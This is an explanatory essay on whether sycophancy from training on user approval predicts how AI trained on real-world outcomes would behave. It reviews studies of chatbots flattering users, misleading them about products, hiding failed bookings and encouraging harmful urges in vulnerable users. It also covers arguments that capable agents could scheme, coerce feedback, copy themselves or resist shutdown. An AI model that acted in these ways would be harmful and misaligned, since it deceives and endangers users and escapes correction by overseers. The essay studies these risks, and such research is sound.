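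In a separate test, the team collected 266 misconceptions and compared convincing endorsements of them with corrections. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the endorsement still scored higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers generally preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the people who held the misconceptions, so vanity can't explain their mistakes.

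The effects of training were less clear. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with this reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some forms. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this training made wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved more of the output, although its correctness had barely changed. The share of wrong answers about stories that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

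This evidence now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story. One of the original researchers defended this as matching earlier work in which human judges hadn't seen the whole story either, but those judges had other help. Because the policy had no way to find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, it could improve only by becoming more persuasive.

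The critics re-ran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the original result may have depended on the older model or its prompts as well. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming models, although the code had also cut roughly a third of the programming prompts. The re-run at least suggests that training is less likely to encourage misleading answers when the policy can find the truth and the reward model can recognise it.

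The case against paid raters doesn't depend on that study. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a false belief, generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring answers then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A reward based only on text can therefore produce sycophancy, although corrections scored higher on most of these prompts.

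Some of the problem arises before anyone rates a response. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, to released chatbots. When a multiple-choice question came with someone's claim about the answer, even base models shifted toward it, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. But when a user merely objected to a correct answer, base models mostly kept it, while released models dropped more than half of the correct answers that had only a narrow lead over the alternative and between 6% and 52% of those with the widest lead.

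The models already caved in this way after learning to imitate example answers, before they trained on preferences. Preference training reduced the caving in one model family, while in another it grew at every stage. The main tests used fairly small models and only two turns of conversation. Developers also often take example answers from earlier chatbots, so imitation may pass on a habit that ratings first created. Still, the sceptic can fairly conclude that a sycophantic chatbot is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding outcomes, since sycophancy appears without user ratings and sometimes without ratings of any kind.

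The reply is that users differ from raters in ways that make the fault worse. A rater is anonymous to the model and reads a stranger's question, whereas a user wrote the question, holds the beliefs in it, and may have months of past conversations that the model can draw on. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having people rate answers to their own prompts produces more sycophancy than using independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

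Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose people who hold a certain false belief choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 80% of the time, and other people do so 30% of the time. If a fifth of the paid raters hold the belief, the raters as a group choose agreement 40% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4). By the standard formula for reward models, agreement then scores 0.4 points below correction, so training would favor correction. Users who stated the belief would choose agreement 80% of the time, which puts it 1.4 points above correction, so training on their choices would favor agreement instead.

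Chandna and colleagues also see an important difference between feedback from users and feedback from paid raters. They don't find the 2024 results very informative about how far standard training on raters' judgments makes models misleading, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has made models misleading in real products. This is a good reason to worry more about users than about raters, but the difference is in who is judging, and users are still judging text even if their judgments are biased.

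### Rewarded for an effect, or aiming at it

Even if training rewards an effect on users, that effect may not become the model's goal. Evolution favoured both curiosity and the wish for children because they helped people leave descendants, but today a very curious person and a person who badly wants a family may live quite differently.

The *behavioral selection model*, a framework from December 2025, applies this idea to AI. It treats training as a filter on the patterns of thinking that drive a model's behaviour. The patterns that survive should be those whose actions during training helped them to survive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the same author, describes several patterns that could pass the filter equally well. A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward itself, or at something close to it, such as staying in use. A *schemer* has some other long-term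 goal and earns reward to gain influence after release. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower aims and habits that happened to score well in training, such as agreeing with the user.

All of these could write the same flattering answer during training. If the company then let its chatbot send messages between conversations, a fitness-seeker might use them to ask for good ratings, or time its requests for when the user is cheerful. A kludge would probably be agreeable in its messages too.

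A sceptic can argue that user approval training mostly produces kludges. A model can raise its score with agreement and warm phrases, without any plan for the user. According to the follow-up, such a model is unlikely to become good at highly unprecedented strategies. If so, a chatbot's flattery is weak evidence about whether a model trained on sales figures would plot to raise them.

But if different motives produce the same behaviour in training, flattery can't show that the model is a kludge either. Tests would have to put the model in situations where the motives lead to different actions, like the one with the messages. And an adviser that has only learned to recommend layoffs before each quarterly report will damage companies whether or not it has a goal. The framework also leaves out reflection, which its author says might turn out to be the main source of an AI's motives.

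### Which failures would carry over

Approval and measured results are both proxies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of failure | With user approval | With measured results |
|---|---|---|
| *Regressional*: choosing by the proxy also selects for its errors | A style of answer scores well partly because cheerful users happened to rate it | An adviser's clients did well partly because their industry was booming |
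| *Extremal*: the proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values | A little warmth improves advice, but an answer made entirely of warmth contains none | Modest sales growth reflects satisfied customers, but record growth reflects pressure selling |
| *Causal*: acting on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal | Careful answers used to be long, so the policy pads its answers | An adviser persuades a firm to relabel a bonus as salary |
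| *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy | A model that wants to stay in use flatters its users | A model that wants to stay in use falsifies the sales records |

Every type appears in both columns, so by this classification the failures are of the same kinds. Measured results may even suffer more from regressional failure. In the simplest model, a measurement equals true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and vary equally, half of a top scorer's lead over the average is luck. If the noise has three times the variance, three-quarters of the lead is luck. A salary measured six months later contains a lot of noise from events in between.

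However, the classification describes how proxies fail and leaves out what a policy has to change to exploit them. A policy can exploit some proxies by padding the text of an answer, but others require it to change something outside the text, such as how a firm's payroll labels a bonus. The sceptic argues that because the reward model is fixed within a round, approval training in that round rewards only changes to the text.

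It is more useful to ask whether approval training and outcome-based training share the cause of a particular failure than whether they are similar in general. An analogy supports a prediction if whatever caused the effect in the familiar case is also present in the new one and nothing new prevents it. For example, engineers can predict the drag on a full-size wing from a small model of any colour in a wind tunnel, as long as they match certain ratios, such as the ratio of the air's inertia to its viscosity.

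Flattery can raise a score when the person giving it can't fully check the work. This is also true of customer surveys and managers' appraisals, so lessons from training on thumbs-ups should apply to AI that companies reward on those measures, even if the companies call them results. The lessons should apply much less to AI rewarded on a bank balance, because a bank balance isn't a person's judgment of the work. Training on a bank balance might encourage fraud or recklessness, but sycophancy in chatbots is weak evidence that it would.

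The prediction that a policy will learn to change the world to raise its score applies only if changes in the world can affect that score. They can't when the reward model is fixed, so good behaviour under that kind of training isn't evidence against the prediction. Testing it requires systems that retrain on live reactions or reward what people go on to do.

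## The case that real-world outcomes would correct approval training

Some researchers think rewarding AI for real-world outcomes would correct the faults of training on user approval. In their view, a thumbs-up is misleading because users give it before they know whether the advice was any good. Tying rewards more closely to consequences would then be an improvement, and the problem of flattery would be a reason to do it sooner.

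### Approving the recipe or tasting the cake

Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious version of this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. Their main complaint is that this limits capability, because training can't reward a better strategy that raters can't recognise. Their counterexample is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Mathematics is a favourable case because a checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and nothing comparable exists for career advice.

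Silver and Sutton want *grounded rewards*, which are signals that come from the environment itself. A health assistant might learn from the user's resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a climate project from carbon dioxide measurements.

For Silver and Sutton, a grounded reward can also come from a person, as long as that person has experienced the result. Someone who eats a cake and calls it tasty is reporting a consequence of the recipe, while a chef who approves the recipe after reading it is predicting one. People's reports of how tired an exercise left them or how much their head still hurts are grounded in the same way.

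By this test, a thumbs-up is grounded when the user is reporting an effect, such as having laughed at a joke, but not when they are predicting one, such as whether a script will work in tomorrow's conversation with their manager. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, alongside profit and exam results. But people often enjoy flattery, so a like can accurately report pleasure and still be a poor measure of whether the advice was good. Grounding removes the error of mispredicting a consequence, but somebody still has to choose the right consequence to measure.

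### User satisfaction as a supervisor

Silver and Sutton's answer is to let the user's feedback guide that choice. They sketch a scheme with two levels, in which a neural network combines measurements from the environment into a reward that suits the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, a very simple version might be

reward = *w*₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + *w*₂ × (hours of sleep) + *w*₃ × (steps taken)

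At the lower level, the agent learns by trial and error to raise this number, without a person judging each suggestion. At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the reward in response. A small amount of human feedback can therefore direct a large amount of automated learning. If the agent urges so much walking that the user's knees hurt, the user complains, and training lowers the weight on steps and may add a term for reported pain. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be exam results until the user complains that they still can't order lunch.

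In this scheme, approval supervises the outcome rewards for as long as the system learns, so it isn't an early stage that later signals replace, and adding outcome rewards wouldn't remove its faults. Misleading satisfaction at this upper level could give the agent a bad goal, whereas a misleading thumbs-up in ordinary training favours a bad answer. But approval at the upper level may also be better informed, because a user with sore knees, for example, has lived with the advice for weeks before judging it.

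Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in the scheme because people could correct a bad reward gradually. Their example is the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened, much as people revise the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming those goals. They say this can't guarantee perfect alignment, and they concede that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene.

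In Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news site, the outer loop could favour recommenders that had changed their audiences. An upper level that judges rewards by months of user satisfaction might similarly keep a reward that led the agent to lower the user's expectations, because a user who expects little is easy to satisfy. This is a guess, since Silver and Sutton report no experiment on their proposal.

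### Rating advice after seeing where it led

A more modest version of the idea has been easier to test. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) still uses ratings but collects them after the consequences of a response. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is meant to stop a chatbot from earning high ratings by making users too optimistic.

Let *U*(*s*, *a*) be the benefit to a user who takes action *a* when the true situation is *s*. For example, *s* might include whether a television has 8K resolution, and *a* might be buying it. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate different averages:

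foresight value = the average of *U*(*s*, *a*) over the situations the user believes likely

hindsight value = the average of *U*(*s*, *a*) over the situations a world model considers likely

A *world model* predicts what will happen when someone acts. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by misleading the user about the television, but its lie can't mislead the world model if the developers keep the conversation out of the model's input. The lie still affects what the user buys, so in the simulation the user ends up with the wrong television and gives the chatbot a low rating.

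Liang and colleagues built simulated tasks in which a chatbot advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each scenario had three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot had access to all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose an option or none, and indicated which of two chatbot services it preferred. In one condition it gave this preference straight after the conversation, and in the other it was first told something about the result, such as whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

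They also computed a true utility that the customer's opinion couldn't affect. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and true utility, and the chatbot trained this way said that no option met the 8K requirement.

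The team then tested two of the shopping chatbots with 200 people, with 10 people per chatbot in each of 10 scenarios. Participants chose which questions to ask and saw replies the chatbots had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

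| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people liked the two chatbots about equally at the moment when a product would normally ask for a rating. A company that relied on immediate thumbs-ups in an A/B test would therefore have found almost no difference between a chatbot that left most customers with regrets and one that didn't.

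However, the experiment was close to a best case for hindsight. People tested the finished chatbots, but a language model supplied the training feedback. The simulated customer could not independently check the chatbot's claims before rating it, whereas a careful paid rater with a search engine would catch some lies. Working out the consequence was also easy, because it only required checking a table of product features.

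Advice about a raise would require a world model that could predict a manager's reaction. Liang and colleagues argue that even if the world model makes mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user, because the mistakes don't depend on what it tells the user. That protects against lying about the situation, but the chatbot could still learn to recommend actions that the world model overrates. If simulated managers gave in to ultimatums more often than real ones do, training would favour ultimatums. Real consequences would expose the mistake, much as Cursor's maker claims that real users expose cheating, but simulation was attractive partly because real people wouldn't have to live with bad advice.

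Hindsight training on shopping alone also made the model more truthful on other tasks, but it reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, the hindsight model averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before this training and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback. On a sycophancy test, where lower is better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 before this training and 0.700 for the immediate-feedback model.

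### What waiting costs

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during a conversation may mislead when consequences come later, and calls for methods that track how users' judgments change. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. Ratings of individual answers would probably not have revealed this loss.

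Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but after weeks of it the user has put off looking honestly at the situation, and rating each answer on its own would not penalise that delay.

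They describe three kinds of training signal that might correct approval training. The cheapest scores each answer for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive one uses a model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. The most expensive involves following users over time and favouring whole conversations that led to less regret.

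Developers reward outcomes directly only if they follow users to see what happens to them. Scoring each answer still means judging text, and predicting the outcome requires a reward model again, although developers could check its predictions against what happened to users. A company with a limited budget that set out to reward outcomes might therefore end up judging text by a better standard. That could be an improvement, but the sceptic's point about fixed reward models would still apply.

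Following users to measure outcomes takes far more data and time than collecting immediate ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that one style of advice beats another by 0.2 standard deviations in immediate ratings, but by only 0.05 in salary six months later, because so much else affects a salary. The number of users needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the salary measure needs 16 times as many. If only one user in 20 answers the follow-up survey, the company needs 320 times as many conversations. It would also have to wait six months, by which time it might have replaced the model.

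Because real-world outcomes are hard to measure, developers may be tempted to choose a later signal that is easy to collect. According to Denton and colleagues, this happened with recommender systems. When platforms found that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, they turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention and engagement. The case for outcomes supports rewarding what users were trying to achieve much more than it supports rewarding return visits, which merely happen later than clicks.

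Tracking how users fare also raises the problem of who decides what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether they want an assistant that carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them, and would let them overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

### An agent that can reach the feedback

Liang and colleagues' chatbots could only talk to customers. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) considers what far more capable agents would do under Silver and Sutton's scheme. Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience. But Byrnes expects the rewards they propose to produce agents that don't care whether people live or die and that cooperate only while the agents themselves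 benefit.

Suppose an AI agent helps a user learn Spanish over five years and is rewarded for the user's exam results. Teaching well is one way to raise the score. A sufficiently capable agent could also copy itself, earn or steal money around the world, and spend it on tutors or research into teaching. It could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. If the reward were based on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the agent could raise the count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

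Silver and Sutton would expect the user to object and the reward to change. Byrnes doubts that this helps, however the two levels fit together. Suppose feedback only adjusts the weights on a hundred measures, such as body mass index, profits and likes. If every combination of weights would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, choosing among them more cleverly doesn't help. Byrnes calls this set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Silver and Sutton also mention in a footnote that the user's feedback could be the agent's overall objective. Byrnes replies that the agent could then score higher by forcing the user to give good feedback.

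The snake-pit argument depends on the claim that *every* combination is dangerous. Byrnes supports this with examples and invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward that can't be gamed, but doesn't prove that none exists. Byrnes suspects that a solution exists and objects mainly that nobody has found it.

Byrnes also accepts that correction works for weaker systems. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward. This stops working when the agent can plan well enough to get around their intervention, which it might do by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. Rewarding results over a shorter period, such as fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from learning by experience.

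In the comments, one reader argued that human feedback would fix the problem in these examples. The reader reasoned that an agent still forming its values would be too weak to force good feedback out of anyone without first receiving bad feedback, so it would learn not to try. Byrnes answered that a chess program may learn early that losing its queen is bad and still discover later that sacrificing the queen can win. He argued that an agent capable of running a company would have to be similarly good at finding exceptions to its early lessons.

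The chess comparison shows that an early lesson need not last. But a chess program can safely try bad sacrifices in millions of practice games, while an agent that made one clumsy attempt to threaten its user would probably give itself away. To avoid detection, the agent would need to work out the plan in advance and succeed the first time. That is much harder than gaming a reward by trial and error, though it is the kind of ability Byrnes has in mind.

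The same reader suggested a different example of gaming the reward, in which the AI learns to produce what people *think* is good. It might propose a convincing AI safety plan that it doesn't expect to work, because people reward this more than an admission that it has no solution. This could happen without anyone being threatened, and more feedback of the same kind would make the problem worse.

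A second reader suspected that this habit would also limit how capable such systems became, since they would write papers and software that looked good but didn't work. Byrnes proposed a form of hindsight feedback based on real consequences, in which people press a reward button only once they are sure of the result. Someone who asked an AI to earn a billion dollars could check the bank account, investigate how the money got there, and wait before pressing. Byrnes expects this to work well enough to be very profitable until the AI can seize the button, but doesn't think it would work for AI safety research, where wrong arguments have persuaded experts and there may be no comparable result to check.

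### Where capability matters

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer if the reward stays the same while the learner's abilities change. In this example, a Spanish tutor is rewarded mainly for the exam result, but the user's satisfaction can change the reward. The first two cases are invented, and the last follows Byrnes.

| What the tutor can do | A way to raise the exam result without teaching better Spanish | What the user's feedback does |
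|---|---|---|
| Write lessons | Drill past exam papers | The user can't hold a conversation, complains, and the reward changes |
| Advise on exams and manage the user's expectations | Recommend an easy exam and praise the user's progress | The user is delighted, so the reward stays the same |
| Act widely in the world and resist being switched off | Bribe or threaten the examiner | The tutor can force the user to approve |

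Silver and Sutton could be right to be optimistic about a tutor that can only write lessons, and Byrnes could also be right to be pessimistic about one that can resist being switched off. They disagree about whether the method that corrects weaker agents would also produce safe ones as capability grows, which experiments with small chatbots can't settle.

Later feedback can help even when the models aren't powerful. Liang and colleagues' models were small, and immediate feedback was enough to make them mislead customers about televisions. A shopping assistant could benefit from feedback given after customers learn how their purchases turned out, whether or not much more powerful agents would take control of how they are graded.

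The tutor that recommends an easy exam is harder to classify. It succeeds because it knows much more Spanish than a beginner, who can't judge their own progress. An AI can have that advantage in one subject long before it is powerful in general. Sycophancy in chatbots arises from a similar gap in knowledge, so the evidence from approval training is relevant here, even though it reveals little about agents that could use force. An independent examiner who tested conversation as well as grammar would catch this tutor, but the most capable tutor would have a reason to bribe the examiner.

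## What models learn when trained on user reactions

If user approval is a step toward rewarding real-world outcomes, a chatbot trained on user reactions should learn to influence what people believe and do, as well as to write text that pleases them. Sceptics expect it to learn almost nothing beyond writing pleasing text.

The evidence concerns three kinds of behaviour. A *surface habit* is a feature of wording that tends to go with high ratings, such as exclamation marks, and a model can pick one up without knowing anything about the user. *Flattery* here means sycophancy of every kind, and it depends on what a particular user wants to hear. *Influence on conduct* means getting the user to do something, and training can reward it only if part of the reward arrives after the user has acted or decided. Models in live products have picked up surface habits and, very probably, flattery. Training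 that rewards influence on conduct has so far been shown only in simulations.

### Hearts and goodbyes

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues trained three versions of one chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which isolates the effect of user reactions unusually well.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
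| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. The team reports the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but reward model scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them mean much. By the standard formula for turning scores into preferences, a gap of 0.25 means that paid raters would choose the answer from the version without hearts roughly 56% of the time.

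Almost any added reward might have caused some of that fall, because it would have taken some training effort away from helpfulness. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 in every version, but adding 0.3 for hearts cut its share of the total from 70% to 54%. A fourth version, with the extra weight on something neutral, would have shown how much of the fall came from this smaller share.

The clearest reward hack was saying goodbye. Users often give a heart to the message that closes a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Both heart-trained versions learned to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish.

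Goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts, though. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. The team's best guess is that most of the increase came from a change in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed.

The chatbot's habit of saying goodbye closely fits the sceptic's account. Users had enjoyed the earlier conversations for reasons other than the goodbyes, so the habit exploited a pattern in old data without making anybody happier. It's less clear whether the cheerful tone fits that account. Live users tapped more hearts, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be just what someone wants. But the published results don't cover users' lives outside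 the chat, so a user who felt better would look the same as one who was coming to depend on the chatbot.

In a later paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta are more doubtful about rewarding reactions directly. They describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. They trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, but judged all of them unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

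Users often skip the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a classifier trained on their ratings learns to score long answers above questions. Users also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the classifier learns to score flattery highly. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs a lot between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier can predict ratings from the topic while ignoring the quality of the answer. It can also base its predictions on how satisfied the user already seemed.

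The team kept two of the classifiers, but only to help rank sample answers for the model to imitate. The main reward came from annotators choosing the more engaging of two answers. Even so, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by as much as 19.4% on the measure of how much people used the characters. Meta was therefore pursuing an outcome, engagement, but it based the reward mostly on judgments of text and relied on users' live behaviour mainly to choose which version to keep.

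Version 12 was the one that failed. In the live test, people used the characters 2.9% less and came back no more regularly. On conversations from users, the reward model had preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, against a usual range of 50–65%, but on Meta's internal conversations it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team now treats a reward model preference above 65% as a warning.

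In that case, the live test caught the fault because people got less out of the new version and used it less. A live test is much less likely to catch a fault that people enjoy.

### Flattery that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

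The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and sided with the users. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

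OpenAI's case is weaker evidence about thumbs than Meta's is about hearts, because several things changed at once and OpenAI doesn't compare two versions that differ only in the thumbs signal. OpenAI writes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. Part of the trouble may also have been dilution, in which adding a new reward shrinks the share of an older, useful one, as the Meta weights illustrate.

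OpenAI said the model not only praised users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Urging someone to act is, at least in form, an attempt to influence what they do. But OpenAI was describing what the model wrote, and nothing in its account suggests that training rewarded what users did next. The model could have learned to encourage rash plans, just as it learned to praise bad poems, because people like reading such responses.

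### How often chatbots flatter now

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2. It counted only *inappropriate agreement*, meaning agreement with a claim that the model should have corrected or at least qualified. On 3,298 test messages, the rate ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. The team designed the messages to elicit agreement, so everyday rates should be lower. The results suggest that developers can nearly eliminate inappropriate agreement on a test like this, but don't show how much any of these models had learned from user reactions.

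Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when a one-paragraph profile of the user appeared just before the message. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% with users who seemed open to it. Models already adjust their honesty to the person, and a reward based on that person's reactions could strengthen this tendency.

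The same study helps answer the earlier question of whether users reward sycophancy more than paid raters do. It compares votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two answers to their own questions, with crowdworkers' choices in an Anthropic dataset. It measures how much more often each group chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| | Users (Chatbot Arena) | Crowdworkers (Anthropic) |
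|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 points | +10.6 points |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 points | +3.4 points |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 points | +12.5 points |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 points | +2.9 points |

Overall, users did not favor agreement more than crowdworkers did, and much of the agreement they rewarded was appropriate. But users did favor it more in the cases where it is most likely to cause harm. This fits the conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward more sycophancy, although the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them.

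In ordinary use too, sycophancy is more common when people ask about relationships. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude's view and 9% when the user didn't.

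Anthropic then invented relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, and trained newer models on them. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. To test the result, Anthropic gave the new models the opening of real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the new training data alone.

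The test conversations came from users who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. User reactions can therefore help a developer find faults even if they aren't used as a reward. But Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts don't show what people did with the advice, so these rates measure only what Claude wrote.

### Four simulated products

Training chatbots on real people to see whether they learn to cause harm would be slow, expensive and hard to defend. Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead. Their method repeats a short cycle:

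1. The current model talks to simulated users, whose opening messages another language model wrote in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the program averages the ratings across the conversation.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The program ignores the rest.
4. KTO, the method that learns from separate good and bad examples, updates the model on every reply in both groups.
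5. The updated model starts the next round.

Most runs began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The team placed it in four kinds of product.

| Environment | The simulated user's situation | What earns high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
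| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
| Political questions | Hints at a political view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

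The model predictably found some of the users the team had built to reward harm, but it needed surprisingly little training to do so. It started out mostly well behaved, apart from some bad action advice and a lot of political agreement, and the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The method has no sophisticated way to search for new strategies, so slight tendencies in the model's ordinary replies must have been enough to build on.

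In the therapy environment, the team then made only some of the users vulnerable. When vulnerable users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice, as expected if targeting earns more approval than treating all users alike. In that run, the notes about each user described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier for the model to identify.

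The model did not need the hint to learn to target vulnerable users. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the team replaced the hint with an arbitrary difference, so that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to encourage harm in users who liked red, and it learned faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another run, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

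The colour result shows that a model can target people without understanding what makes them vulnerable, as long as some cue predicts who will approve. This is more like a collection of narrow habits than a plan, which favours the sceptic's view of what such training teaches a model. The lack of a plan doesn't protect users who like red from being targeted.

Harmful behaviour also increased sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although the team tuned the training less for them. All of these models are far smaller and weaker than the chatbots people use today. A stronger model might resist the training better or become better at exploiting the ratings, and these runs don't show which.

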